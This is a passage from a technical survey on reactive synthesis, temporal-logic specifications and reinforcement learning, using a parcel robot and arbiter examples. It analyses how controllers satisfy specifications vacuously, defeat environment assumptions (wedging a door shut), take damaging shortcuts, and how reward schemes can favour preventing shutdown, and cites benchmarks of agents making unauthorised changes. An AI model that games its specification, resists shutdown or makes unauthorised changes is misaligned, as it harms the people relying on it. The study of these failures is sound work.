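The tool then turns the machine into a circuit and can use any remaining free outputs to save gates. A horn that is always on needs no more gates than one that is always off. Connecting the horn to an existing signal, such as the one that drives the wheels, adds no gates either.

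### How SYNTCOMP scores controllers

Developers also have a competitive reason to produce small circuits. SYNTCOMP, the annual reactive synthesis competition, began in 2014. Under the rules that Jacobs and colleagues describe for 2018 to 2021, one ranking counts the problems that a tool solves correctly within an hour each. For synthesis, the organisers use a model checker to confirm that each controller satisfies its specification. A separate quality ranking scores tools by the number of gates in their circuits.

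The quality score compares a circuit's size with that of a reference solution. Under the rules in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016), a circuit earns 2 points if it is the same size as the reference, 1 if it is 10 times larger, 0 if it is at least 100 times larger, and 3 if it is 10 times smaller. These values fit the formula 2 − log₁₀(size / reference size), with a minimum of 0, so halving a circuit's size adds about 0.3 points. In *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (2017), the reference is the smallest solution that any competing tool has produced.

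Since each solved problem can earn about 2 points, a tool may rank well mainly by solving many problems. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016) acknowledges this, calling the early quality rankings somewhat unsatisfactory and noting that many other natural measures of quality exist. Solution size can still affect the ranking. In the 2018 LTL track, the bounded-synthesis tool BoWSer solved fewer problems than ltlsynt (212 against 239) but had a higher quality score (315 against 258). In 2021, Strix led with 793 points, followed by ltlsynt with 543.

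For 2022, the SYNTCOMP organisers replaced the separate sequential and parallel tracks with rankings by elapsed time and by processor time. The 2024 competition had tracks for LTL, LTLf and parity games, according to *Data, scripts, and results from SYNTCOMP 2024* (2024). The programme of the SYNT 2026 synthesis workshop opens with the 2026 results. The published quality rules do not deduct points from a controller that sounds its horn all night.

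Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) use large reasoning models to produce circuits, then check them with verification tools, which supply a counterexample if the check fails. In such a system, the choice among correct circuits depends on which one the model proposes first.

### Permissive strategies

A tool can leave some choices for later. Diverse planning gives the principal several complete plans to compare, while a permissive strategy lets the agent choose among several options as it acts. *Permissive Strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) studies strategies that return a set of allowed moves in each situation. One strategy is more permissive than another if it allows all the behaviour the other allows, and more.

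For a safety property such as `G ¬in_lab`, a most permissive winning strategy exists whenever the controller can win. It allows every move after which the controller can still keep the robot out of the laboratory. For `F delivered`, there may be no such strategy. Suppose the robot can wait any number of times before delivering. A strategy that lets it wait up to 10 times can still win, as can one with any other fixed limit. But a strategy that allowed every finite number of waits could never forbid the next one, so it would also allow the robot to wait forever.

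Bernet and colleagues therefore aim for less. They prove that whenever the controller can win, some winning strategy allows all the behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy. A memoryless strategy chooses its moves from the current state alone. Pooling the moves of these strategies would not work. Suppose halls A and B are connected and both lead to the office. One memoryless strategy goes from A through B to the office, and another goes from B through A. A robot allowed the moves of both can walk back and forth between the halls forever and never reach the office. The permissive strategy prevents this by counting visits to certain states and forbidding moves that would exceed a limit, which in effect turns the parity game into a safety game.

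If DIRECT, AROUND and TIDY never pass through the same state twice, a permissive strategy for the robot must allow all three. It need not allow LATE, in which the robot stays in the same state for 1,000 steps. If the principal learns about the vase later, they can delete the moves that break it, and AROUND and TIDY remain. Until then, something must still pick one of the allowed moves at each step. If the robot takes the first move on the list, the order of the list is again the tie-breaking rule.

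### Control improvisation

Fremont, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Control Improvisation*, make random variation part of the task. This is useful for generating music or test inputs, and for patrol robots whose routes should be hard to predict. The user supplies a hard requirement, a soft requirement, limits on the length of a trace, and two numbers, ε and ρ. An improviser is a random generator of traces that meets three conditions:

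- every trace satisfies the hard requirement and the length limits;
- a trace also satisfies the soft requirement with probability at least 1 − ε;
- no single trace has a probability above ρ.

Let I be the set of traces that meet the hard requirement and the length limits, and A the subset that also meets the soft requirement. Since each trace can have probability at most ρ, an improviser exists exactly when ρ|I| ≥ 1 and ρ|A| ≥ 1 − ε.

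Suppose the robot's formula is the hard requirement, there is no soft requirement, and the length limit admits all four plans. With ρ = 1/4, each plan must have probability 1/4. DIRECT and LATE break the vase, so it breaks half the time. If the principal adds "the vase never breaks" as a soft requirement with ε = 0.1, A contains only AROUND and TIDY, so ρ must be at least 0.45. At ρ = 0.45, AROUND and TIDY each have probability 0.45, and DIRECT and LATE share the remaining 0.1.

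The principal still has to think of the vase and choose ε and ρ. For larger values of ρ, many distributions meet the conditions, and the tool must choose one. The result also depends on which behaviours count as different traces in the model. Suppose there is no soft requirement, the length limit excludes LATE, and the model includes 98 versions of DIRECT that differ only in the robot's speed. With AROUND and TIDY, that makes 100 traces, and if ρ = 1/100, the robot breaks the vase 98% of the time.

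## How learned policies choose

Unlike planners and synthesis tools, which work from a model of the world, a reinforcement learning agent starts without one. It acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to get more of them. To train the parcel robot this way, its designers have to turn `F delivered ∧ G ¬in_lab` into rewards, and how they do this affects which of the four plans the robot learns.

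### From a formula to rewards

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The learner doesn't know these probabilities. Shao explains that most methods translate the formula into an automaton, combine it with the MDP and define rewards on the result.

The states of this product MDP are pairs (s, q), where s is the state of the world and q is the state of the automaton. At each step, the environment determines the new s, and q changes according to L(s), the set of propositions true in s. The automaton state gives the policy the memory it needs. For `F at_dock ∧ F at_office`, q records whether the robot has already been to the dock, which the robot's current position doesn't show.

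*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses automata that accept an infinite trace if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. The basic scheme it describes gives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The method updates the automaton state q as the agent moves, rather than building the whole product of the automaton and the environment, which could be very large.

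If the transition probabilities are known, learning is unnecessary. De Giacomo and colleagues describe the standard method, which finds parts of the product where the agent can stay forever and keep returning to accepting states. It then computes a strategy that maximises the probability of reaching one of these parts.

The parcel robot's automaton has the same three states as in forward search, and only "delivered" is accepting. The world state s includes the vase, so the policy can react to it. But the reward depends only on the automaton state q, which changes the same way whether the vase is whole or broken.

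### Policies with equal satisfaction probability

A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a trace it produces satisfies the formula. All four of the robot's plans have a satisfaction probability of 1, and so does a policy that picks one of them at random. An objective that maximises only this probability therefore ranks all these policies equally.

When policies differ in their probability of satisfying the specification, maximising that probability can lead to worse behaviour. Suppose the door has a 1% chance of jamming and trapping the robot. AROUND and TIDY then have a satisfaction probability of 0.99, while DIRECT and LATE still have 1. The learner will break the vase every time to avoid a 1% risk of failing to deliver.

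### The effect of discounting

Most reinforcement learning discounts future rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward at position t counts as γᵗ times its value. Suppose the robot receives a single reward of 1 when it delivers the parcel, at position 4, 6, 9 or 1,004. Its plans then have these scores:

| Plan | No discounting (γ = 1) | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | 1 | 0.996 | 0.656 |
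| AROUND | 1 | 0.994 | 0.531 |
| TIDY | 1 | 0.991 | 0.387 |
| LATE | 1 | 0.366 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |

DIRECT scores highest for every γ strictly between 0 and 1 because it is the shortest plan. γ affects only the margin. If the robot instead receives a reward of 1 at every step after the delivery, as in the scheme with accepting states, each score at γ = 0.9 is 10 times as large and the ranking stays the same.

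Discounting selects the faster plan, which breaks the vase, even though the principal never asked for speed. Designers discount partly to keep the total reward of an endless run finite, and partly because LTL is hard to learn without it. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), Alur, Bastani and colleagues point out that LTL is sensitive to small changes in transition probabilities. For example, if the robot has no chance of drifting into the laboratory, it satisfies `G ¬in_lab` with probability 1. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance at every step, it will almost surely enter eventually, so the probability is 0. No realistic amount of training data can distinguish the two cases. Alur and colleagues therefore study a version of LTL with built-in discounting, which makes the distant future matter less.

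Another method, eventual discounting, makes the four plans tie again by discounting each further visit to an accepting state but not the time between visits. At γ = 0.9, each plan scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Jackermeier and Abate note that for a formula such as `F a`, this method gives the same return to every policy that eventually reaches `a`, however long it takes. They discount every step instead because they want efficient policies, and accept that the satisfaction probability may be slightly lower.

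The loss can be substantial if γ is small. Suppose the direct route runs so close to the laboratory that the robot has a 15% chance of slipping into it before delivering. DIRECT then scores 0.85 × 0.656 = 0.558, still higher than AROUND's 0.531. At γ = 0.9, saving two steps raises the score as long as the risk of failure is below 19%, since 0.9² = 0.81. At γ = 0.999, the risk must be below about 0.2%.

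Discounting every step also favours policies that visit accepting states often. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) illustrates this with two actions. Action A is sure to satisfy the formula but earns an average reward of 1/2 per step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state, where the agent earns 1 per step, and otherwise to a dead end. If α is above 1/2 and γ is close enough to 1, the learner picks B and risks violating the formula. Likewise, under `G F at_dock` a robot earns the most reward by never leaving its dock.

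Some methods aim to remove this conflict. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) designs rewards so that a policy maximizes expected discounted reward exactly when it maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification. Shao reports that earlier algorithms with such guarantees depend on settings that are hard to choose, and that poor choices can lead to suboptimal policies. Even a perfect guarantee would leave the robot's four plans tied, because they all have the highest possible satisfaction probability.

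### Exploration, initial weights and training length

When several behaviours earn the same reward, the training process determines which one the policy learns. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the learner estimates the future reward for each action in each state. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the usual way to explore, in which the learner takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

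Random exploration tends to find short plans first. Suppose the robot picks at random from three actions at every step, and each plan requires one exact sequence of actions. It then follows DIRECT in 1 of 81 attempts on average, AROUND in 1 of 729 and TIDY in 1 of 19,683. In 1,000 attempts, it would typically complete DIRECT about 12 times and AROUND once or twice, and would probably never complete TIDY.

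After the first few deliveries by DIRECT, the estimates along that route rise above zero while most others stay at zero. The robot now follows DIRECT except when it explores. If training stops at this point, DIRECT is the learned policy, even without discounting.

With enough exploration, Q-learning finds the true value of each action. Without discounting, all actions after which the robot can still deliver have the same value, so the order in which the code lists them may determine which one the robot takes, as it did in depth-first search. If waiting leaves the state unchanged and comes first in the list, the robot may wait forever. Its value estimates would still be correct, because at each step it could still deliver later.

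Neural networks add another source of variation because they start with random weights, so their first estimates favour some actions for reasons unrelated to the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network, lose the guarantee of converging to an optimal policy. Two training runs that differ only in their random numbers can therefore end with different plans. DeepLTL, which trains one policy for many formulas, compares the possible paths through the automaton and follows the one with the highest learned value. If two ways of satisfying a formula are equally good, errors in these values determine which one it follows.

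Sometimes the designers' settings determine which satisfying behaviour emerges. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained transformers on recorded runs through a grid with bombs and goal cells. The training objective was αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂, where L₁ penalises violations of the formula and L₂ penalises departures from the recorded runs. For the formula `G ¬bomb`, one type of model, the Decision Transformer, gave these results:

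| Weight α | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | always hits a bomb |
| 0.6 | never hits a bomb, never reaches a goal |
| 0.8 | never hits a bomb, always reaches a goal |

The policies at 0.6 and 0.8 both satisfy the formula completely. The researchers used three training runs per setting. A second type of model, the Trajectory Transformer, improved much less, with its satisfaction rate for the same formula rising from 35% to 50% at best.

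### Reward machines

A reward machine responds only to what its edges specify. In the simple form that Toro Icarte and colleagues use for their examples, each edge has a number and a condition on the current propositions. When the condition holds, the machine follows the edge and outputs the number as the reward.

A machine for the parcel robot needs two edges out of its initial state, both of which end the task. The edge with the condition `in_lab` gives 0, and the edge with the condition `delivered ∧ ¬in_lab` gives 1. Otherwise the machine stays where it is and gives 0. When DIRECT breaks the vase, neither condition becomes true, so the machine stays in its initial state and gives 0.

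In the coffee-delivery example of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the edge that gives the reward for delivery has the condition "at the office and not on a decoration". If the designers removed the condition about decorations from every edge, a route over them would earn the same reward as a route around them, and with discounting the shorter route would have the higher return.

In the general form of the machine, the reward function it outputs can depend on any detail of the world state, including the vase, but someone still has to write that function. The designers could also train the robot to minimise a cost function subject to the formula, but they would have to specify that function too.

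### After the automaton has accepted

Jackermeier and Abate give an example of an automaton that moves to an accepting state when it observes `b` and then stays there whatever happens. The automaton for `¬in_lab U delivered` likewise stays in an accepting state after the delivery. From then on, every action earns the same reward, so training doesn't favour any action over another.

Under `F delivered ∧ G ¬in_lab`, interpreted over infinite traces, the robot still learns to stay out of the laboratory but gains nothing by leaving the vase alone.

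If training episodes end at the delivery, the robot never practises what comes next, so its behaviour after the delivery depends on how the network generalises from earlier situations. If the robot earns a reward at every step after the delivery, and someone can switch it off, the reward favours policies that prevent the shutdown. A single reward at delivery doesn't create that incentive.

### Language models under temporal-logic rules

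In many newer agents, a language model proposes actions and a separate program removes those that temporal-logic rules forbid. The model's training determines how likely each remaining action is.

Suppose a model planning for the parcel robot proposes a shortcut through the laboratory with probability 50%, DIRECT with 20%, AROUND with 25% and TIDY with 5%. If the checker rejects the shortcut and the model generates new plans until one passes, the probabilities become 40% for DIRECT, 50% for AROUND and 10% for TIDY. AROUND is still 1.25 times as likely as DIRECT.

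A language model's learned tendencies may break ties better than the order of a list does. The model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so it may avoid a vase that nobody mentioned. But the principal can't tell from the formula whether it will, and this tendency can change when the developers replace the model.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a checker for agents that call software tools. One of its rules requires a customer-service agent to identify the customer before opening an order. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether adding it to the run so far would violate the rules. If it would, the system makes the model try again. After a fixed number of failures, the system issues an error call that changes nothing and so breaks no rule.

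They tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and ran each experiment three times. "Utility" is the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

| Model with Agent-C | Runs that obey the rules | Retail utility | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 80.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 73.6% | 42.8% |
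| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 53.3% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 42.1% | 39.3% |

The checker did not make the agents less useful overall. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 93% of retail runs and had a utility of 76.5%. But even when it obeyed the rules in every run, it failed more than half of the airline tasks. Utility also differed widely between models given the same rules and tasks. Part of the difference could come from the method, since Agent-C steers open models token by token but can only re-prompt commercial ones. When Kamath and colleagues re-prompted Qwen3-8B too, its retail utility was 36.5%, less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

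The study also reports 0% harm in 34 adversarial tasks, in which a user tries to get the agent to do something forbidden. This adds little to the 100% obedience result, because the study counts harm only when the agent breaks a rule and completes the forbidden task. An agent that damaged something the rules don't cover would score zero for harm.

In *LogicGuard* by Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), one language model chooses actions, and a second reviews the completed runs and writes new LTL rules for it. One rule forbids an agent that already has a wooden pickaxe from making another. On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. In the game Minecraft, the average number of actions needed to mine a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8, although each average comes from at most five runs.

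Gokhale and colleagues also observed that agents without such rules often keep acting after finishing the task. In the household tasks, they pick up and put down objects that are already in place, and in Minecraft, they mine more blocks than they need. The rules block some of this because it wastes actions, not because it might damage something.

### Whether studies measure unwanted changes

Few studies of agents under temporal-logic rules measure unwanted changes that the rules don't cover. Kamath and colleagues measure obedience, utility and harm as defined above. Gokhale and colleagues measure completion, the number of actions, and failed or unsafe actions. Ansarifard and colleagues measure satisfaction, reward, and how often the agent reaches a goal or hits a bomb. None of them reports other changes separately. Gokhale and colleagues could have started with their existing propositions,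 which record whether household objects are open, stained or burnt.

Other work on such agents also focuses on the stated constraints. In *SafeMind* (2025), temporal constraints are the hardest kind for language-model agents that control robots or simulated bodies, partly because the models miscount steps. An agent that checks constraints just before each action reached a success rate of 84.0% on temporal constraints and 92.5% overall. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines a "safe success rate" as the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies the formula. By this measure, DIRECT counts as a full success unless the test for correct completion covers the vase.

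Some recent benchmarks test whether an agent that completes its task also causes damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success" and studies it in coding agents, which may, for example, finish a task but delete unrelated files along the way. It notes that earlier studies mostly check for harm without checking whether the agent also completed its task.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and used a deterministic checker to detect changes the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. They were most common when the instructions were ambiguous, but the rate still averaged 8.4% in tasks with clear instructions, where the difficulty lay in how the data and tools were connected.

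These figures don't show how much temporal-logic rules would help. A rule can block an unauthorised change only if its author could describe that change in advance.

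## Vacuous satisfaction and defeated assumptions

A controller can satisfy a formula while ignoring something the formula mentions. Suppose the parcel robot must also answer a bell, and the principal writes `G (bell → F at_desk)`, meaning that whenever the bell rings, the robot is at the desk then or later. A robot that parks at the desk and never leaves satisfies the formula, and would behave the same if there were no bell.

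This is vacuous satisfaction, in which some part of the formula has no effect on whether the formula holds. The principal presumably mentioned the bell for a reason, so a tool that rules out vacuous controllers may get closer to what the principal meant without further instructions.

### A test for vacuity

*Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, by Armoni, Fix and colleagues, describes and extends a vacuity test devised by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. The test replaces a subformula with true or false, whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. That value is false if the subformula lies under an even number of negations and true if the number is odd. The left side of an implication counts as one negation, because `a → b` means `¬a ∨ b`. If the system still satisfies the strengthened formula, the subformula did not affect whether the system satisfied the original.

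In the robot's formula, `bell` is on the left of the implication, so the test replaces it with true. This gives `G F at_desk`, which the parked robot satisfies, so it satisfies the original formula whether or not the bell rings. Replacing `at_desk` with false gives `G ¬bell`, which fails as soon as somebody rings, so satisfaction does depend on `at_desk`.

The test comes from model checking, in which a program checks whether a design satisfies a formula. If the design fails, the program produces a run that violates the formula, but if it passes, most programs give no explanation. "Every request is eventually granted" may pass only because the design never sends a request. Armoni and colleagues quote a 1997 report by the verification group at IBM's Haifa laboratory, which found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that vacuous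 passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The 20% comes from one group's experience with hardware in the 1990s, so it is weak evidence of how often robots or software agents satisfy their formulas vacuously.

The test can miss vacuity if it replaces only one occurrence of a repeated subformula. For example, `G (p → p)` is true whatever p is, but replacing only the first p with true gives `G p`, replacing only the second with false gives `G ¬p`, and a system may fail both. Armoni and colleagues instead replace every occurrence with the same new proposition, which can be true or false at each position, and check whether the formula holds for every choice of those values.

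All four plans pass the test for the original parcel task, `F delivered ∧ G ¬in_lab`. Replacing `delivered` with false, or `in_lab` with true, produces a formula that no plan can satisfy, so satisfaction depends on both propositions. The test can't distinguish DIRECT, which breaks the vase, from a plan that delivers at the same step and leaves the vase whole, because neither the original formula nor the strengthened ones include the vase.

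### The arbiter that ignores its clients

Synthesis tools can produce vacuous controllers too, and bounded synthesis, which looks for a controller with the fewest states, is especially prone to it. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Vacuity in synthesis*, use the same kind of two-client arbiter as the lecture notes *Reactive Synthesis*. With requests r₁ and r₂ from the clients and grants g₁ and g₂ from the arbiter, the specification is

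`G (r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G (r₂ → F g₂) ∧ G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)`

The smallest controller is the two-state machine that alternates grants regardless of requests. Replacing r₁ with true turns the first part into `G F g₁`, and replacing r₂ with true turns the second into `G F g₂`, both of which this controller satisfies.

A controller can show that r₁ matters only if `G F g₁` fails on at least one of its traces. Such a trace satisfies `F G ¬g₁`, so client 1 receives no grants after some point. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues call `F G ¬g₁` a witness formula and a trace that satisfies it an interesting witness. The controller must still meet the specification, so it can permanently stop granting client 1 access only if client 1 eventually stops asking.

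The next controller their tool produced has an interesting witness for each client. On one trace, it grants access to client 2 at every step and never to client 1. On another, it grants access to client 1 at every step after the first.

Some witness formulas are useless because every controller has a trace that satisfies them. For example, replacing g₁ with false gives `G ¬r₁`, whose negation is `F r₁`. Every controller has a trace that satisfies `F r₁` because the client decides when to make requests. The distinction between inputs and outputs therefore matters in synthesis, although it makes no difference in model checking.

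### Why LTL cannot require a witness

LTL describes one trace at a time, so no LTL formula can require a controller to have an interesting witness. Suppose client 1 makes a request at the first step of a trace of the alternating arbiter. Another controller can produce the same trace by alternating grants whenever client 1 starts with a request. If this controller otherwise grants access only on request, it has interesting witnesses for both clients. If client 1 makes no request at the first step, we swap the two cases. So every trace of the alternating arbiter is also a trace of some non-vacuous controller. An LTL formula that accepts all non-vacuous controllers must accept all these traces, and therefore the alternating arbiter.

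Bloem, Chockler and colleagues turn to CTL\*, a logic that adds the quantifiers A ("on every trace") and E ("on some trace") to LTL. If φ is the specification and φ[ψ ← ⊥] is the result of strengthening it at ψ, they require

`A φ ∧ E ¬φ[ψ₁ ← ⊥] ∧ E ¬φ[ψ₂ ← ⊥] ∧ …`

with one E-part for each proposition that they test. Ordinary bounded synthesis handles only the A-part. For each E-part, they build an automaton for the witness formula and let the solver choose one path through the pairs of controller state and automaton state:

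1. The solver marks the initial pair.
2. Every marked pair must have at least one marked successor, so the path never ends.
3. Each marked pair has a number, which must fall at every step except when the path leaves an accepting state.

A natural number cannot decrease forever, so the path must keep returning to accepting states and therefore corresponds to an interesting witness. These additions do not change the problem's asymptotic complexity. *Bounded Synthesis for Streett, Rabin, and CTL∗* (Khalimov and Bloem, 2017) extends bounded synthesis to all of CTL\*.

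### More and less vacuous controllers

Requiring one interesting witness per proposition is weak, since an arbiter would pass even if it responded to requests in a single rare situation and alternated grants in all others. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues therefore compare controllers by the input sequences on which they produce interesting witnesses. Controller B is less vacuous than controller A if, for every witness formula, B produces a witness on every input sequence where A does, and for at least one witness formula, B also produces a witness on sequences where A does not.

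If neither client ever makes a request, the second arbiter above still grants client 2 access infinitely often. With a limit of four states, the tool found a less vacuous arbiter that eventually stops granting access to either client in this case. No arbiter of any size is less vacuous than this one.

Other specifications have no single least vacuous controller. For `(r → X g₁) ∧ (r → X g₂) ∧ X (g₁ ∨ g₂)`, a request at the first step requires both grants at the second step, and without a request one grant is enough. A controller can show that the request matters for g₁ by withholding g₁ when there is no request, or do the same with g₂, but it can't withhold both because the specification always requires at least one grant. The two resulting controllers are both least vacuous and neither is better than the other, so the tool still has to choose arbitrarily.

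There may also be no least vacuous controller. The formula `G r → F g` requires a grant at some point if r stays true forever. After r is false once, the controller no longer has to grant anything. A controller that waits 10 steps to see whether r becomes false avoids some unnecessary grants, and one that waits 11 steps avoids more. Each extra step of waiting requires another state. A controller that waited forever would violate the specification if r never became false.

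Even a least vacuous controller may take actions that the specification does not require. For `G (r → F g)`, one two-state controller grants nothing unless it receives a request. Another issues a grant at the first step even if no request ever arrives. The order ranks them equally because the witness formula `F G ¬g` concerns only long-run behaviour. A penalty for each unnecessary grant would distinguish them.

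There are finitely many controllers with a given number of states, so at least one is least vacuous. The tool repeatedly improves a controller until it can't find a less vacuous one of that size. The user can then stop or allow more states. Each round adds variables to the solver's problem, which may eventually become too hard to solve.

### Recovering missing requirements

Bloem, Chockler and colleagues conjecture that non-vacuous controllers are likely to be closer to what the user intended. To test something similar, they took three published specifications of two-client arbiters, removed some requirements and ran non-vacuous synthesis on what was left:

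| Arbiter | What the reduced specification no longer required | Rounds of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| "Next" | that a grant follow only from a request one step earlier | 3 |
| "Full" | that the arbiter avoid unnecessary grants | 4 |
| "Pnueli" | that the arbiter withdraw a grant after the request ends | 1 |

In all three cases, the final controller differed from the one the tool built directly from the full original specification, but it still satisfied that specification. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues stress that this is not guaranteed in general. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove their method captures the user's intent, especially since nobody in industry specifies real systems for synthesis. They leave a user study to future work.

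The three cases also favour the method, because each missing requirement limited unrequested grants, which are what the witness formulas detect. If the researchers had instead removed the rule against granting both clients access at once, the witness formulas would have provided no comparable basis for restoring it.

The extra work is manageable on small problems. In a test of both methods on 164 benchmark specifications, with a limit of one hour each, non-vacuous synthesis ran out of time on three specifications that ordinary bounded synthesis solved.

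### Vacuity in the specification itself

Sometimes every controller that satisfies a specification does so vacuously, so choosing a different controller cannot remove the vacuity. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues give the example `G (busy → F grant) ∧ G (¬busy → F grant)`, which mentions `busy` but is equivalent to `G F grant`. They call a formula inherently vacuous if replacing one of its subformulas with a new, universally quantified proposition yields an equivalent formula. They prove that, if systems may have several runs, a formula is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously.

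A tool can check for inherent vacuity before it builds anything. For synthesis, Fisman and colleagues show that the check can run in doubly exponential time, the same bound as for realizability.

Researchers have measured how common the problem is in GR(1), the fragment of LTL in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the system. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, write a GR(1) specification as

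`(φ_init ∧ G φ_inv ∧ G F φ₁ ∧ … ∧ G F φₘ) → (ψ_init ∧ G ψ_inv ∧ G F ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ G F ψₙ)`

Each φ and ψ may contain X but no other temporal operator.

Maoz and Shalom (2020) found in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* that vacuities are common in benchmark specifications from the literature. Their method computes a "vacuity core", which helps the engineer find the cause of a vacuity. Removing a vacuous element leaves the set of correct controllers unchanged, and they report that it may significantly shorten synthesis. But an engineer who simply deletes the element may miss the more important point that a requirement someone deliberately wrote has no effect.

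### Making the assumption false

A GR(1) specification is an implication that requires the system to meet its guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a system can also satisfy the specification by making the environment violate those assumptions, without doing what the principal wanted.

In the building whose staff can lock the only permitted corridor, the principal settled for a weaker goal, `G F corridor_open → F delivered`. Suppose the robot can also wedge the corridor door shut permanently. If it does so at the first step, `corridor_open` is false from then on, and so is `G F corridor_open`. The implication is then true, so the robot never has to deliver anything. If wedging the door takes one move and delivering takes four, a solver that looks for the shortest route to a winning position may well have the robot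 wedge the door.

Kupferman and Vardi's test detects this. Replacing the whole right side, `F delivered`, with false leaves `¬G F corridor_open`, which the robot still satisfies. But requiring one interesting witness would not be enough, because a robot that wedges the door shut unless the bell rings at the first step would produce one and still defeat the assumption on all other runs.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises the team's owners a victory provided no player gets injured, and then injures a player shortly before the end. The paper's technical example is an arbiter with one client. The assumption is that the client makes infinitely many requests but never repeats one before receiving a grant. The guarantee is that the arbiter grants every request at the next step. An arbiter that never grants anything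 satisfies this specification, because after the first request the client must either stay silent forever or ask again without having received a grant, and both violate the assumption.

The plain implication treats three of the four possible outcomes as equally good. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues contrast it with a ranking that rewards the system for meeting its guarantees in any case, and with a cooperative ranking in which the environment's success counts too:

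| Assumption | Guarantee | Plain implication | Reward for guarantees | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| fails | holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| holds | fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| fails | fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order within each column matters. The robot with the wedge produces the outcome in the last row, which is as good as any other under the plain implication but the worst under the cooperative ranking.

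A system can also satisfy its specification vacuously when an assumption fails for reasons outside the system's control. Suppose a flight-control system assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 100 or more arrive, the implication is already true, so the system may stop serving planes altogether. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues would like a system to meet its guarantees as well as possible in such cases, and to keep trying to meet them even when success isn't guaranteed. They note that optimising for other properties, such as circuit size, may produce a system that stops responding.

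### Ways to protect assumptions

GR(1) synthesis partly remedies this by requiring the system to meet its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment meets its safety assumptions. This excludes the arbiter that never grants anything, because it breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before the client has violated any assumption. But if the guarantee only requires a grant eventually, the arbiter doesn't break it at any particular step, so it can again satisfy the specification without granting anything.

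Engineers can also check the assumption in advance. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe a test that swaps the roles of system and environment and determines whether the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. If it can, no synthesized system can force it to violate the assumption. The assumption about the robot's building fails this test because the staff can't open a door that the robot has wedged shut. The test also rejects many assumptions that a well-behaved system would leave intact.

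*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) includes a safeguard in its definition of an environment assumption, partly because an agent that makes its assumption false loses its model of the world without necessarily reaching its goal.

Other methods construct the system and its environment together. If a tool looks for any pair that jointly satisfies the specification, the system may work only with that one environment. Assume-guarantee synthesis, which Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues also survey, requires the pair to satisfy both specifications together and each component to still meet its own specification if any other correct component replaces its partner. For some specifications no such pair exists, even though two components could satisfy them by agreeing on exactly what each will do. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues conclude that every approach they reviewed falls short of at least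 one of their goals.

### Leaving the environment able to succeed

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) addresses the problem by placing an additional requirement on the controller. In the paper's example, two robots share a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the outer columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. The first robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The assumption is that the second robot visits the other two corners infinitely often.

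Both robots could succeed by taking turns in the middle, but the synthesis tool slugs returned a different strategy. Once the second robot has moved to the upper row, the first moves to the lower left corner, which the second robot needs to visit, and stays there forever. If the second robot doesn't move at the start, the first parks in the middle column and blocks the way. In both cases the assumption fails, so the strategy is formally correct even though neither robot completes its task.

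Majumdar and colleagues require the strategy to be non-conflicting, meaning that after every finite sequence of moves that can arise under it, the environment must still have a continuation that satisfies its liveness assumptions. The strategy from slugs violates this requirement as soon as the first robot settles in the corner, and the parcel robot violates it when it wedges the door. Like the existence of an interesting witness, this requirement concerns which traces are possible, so no LTL formula can replace it.

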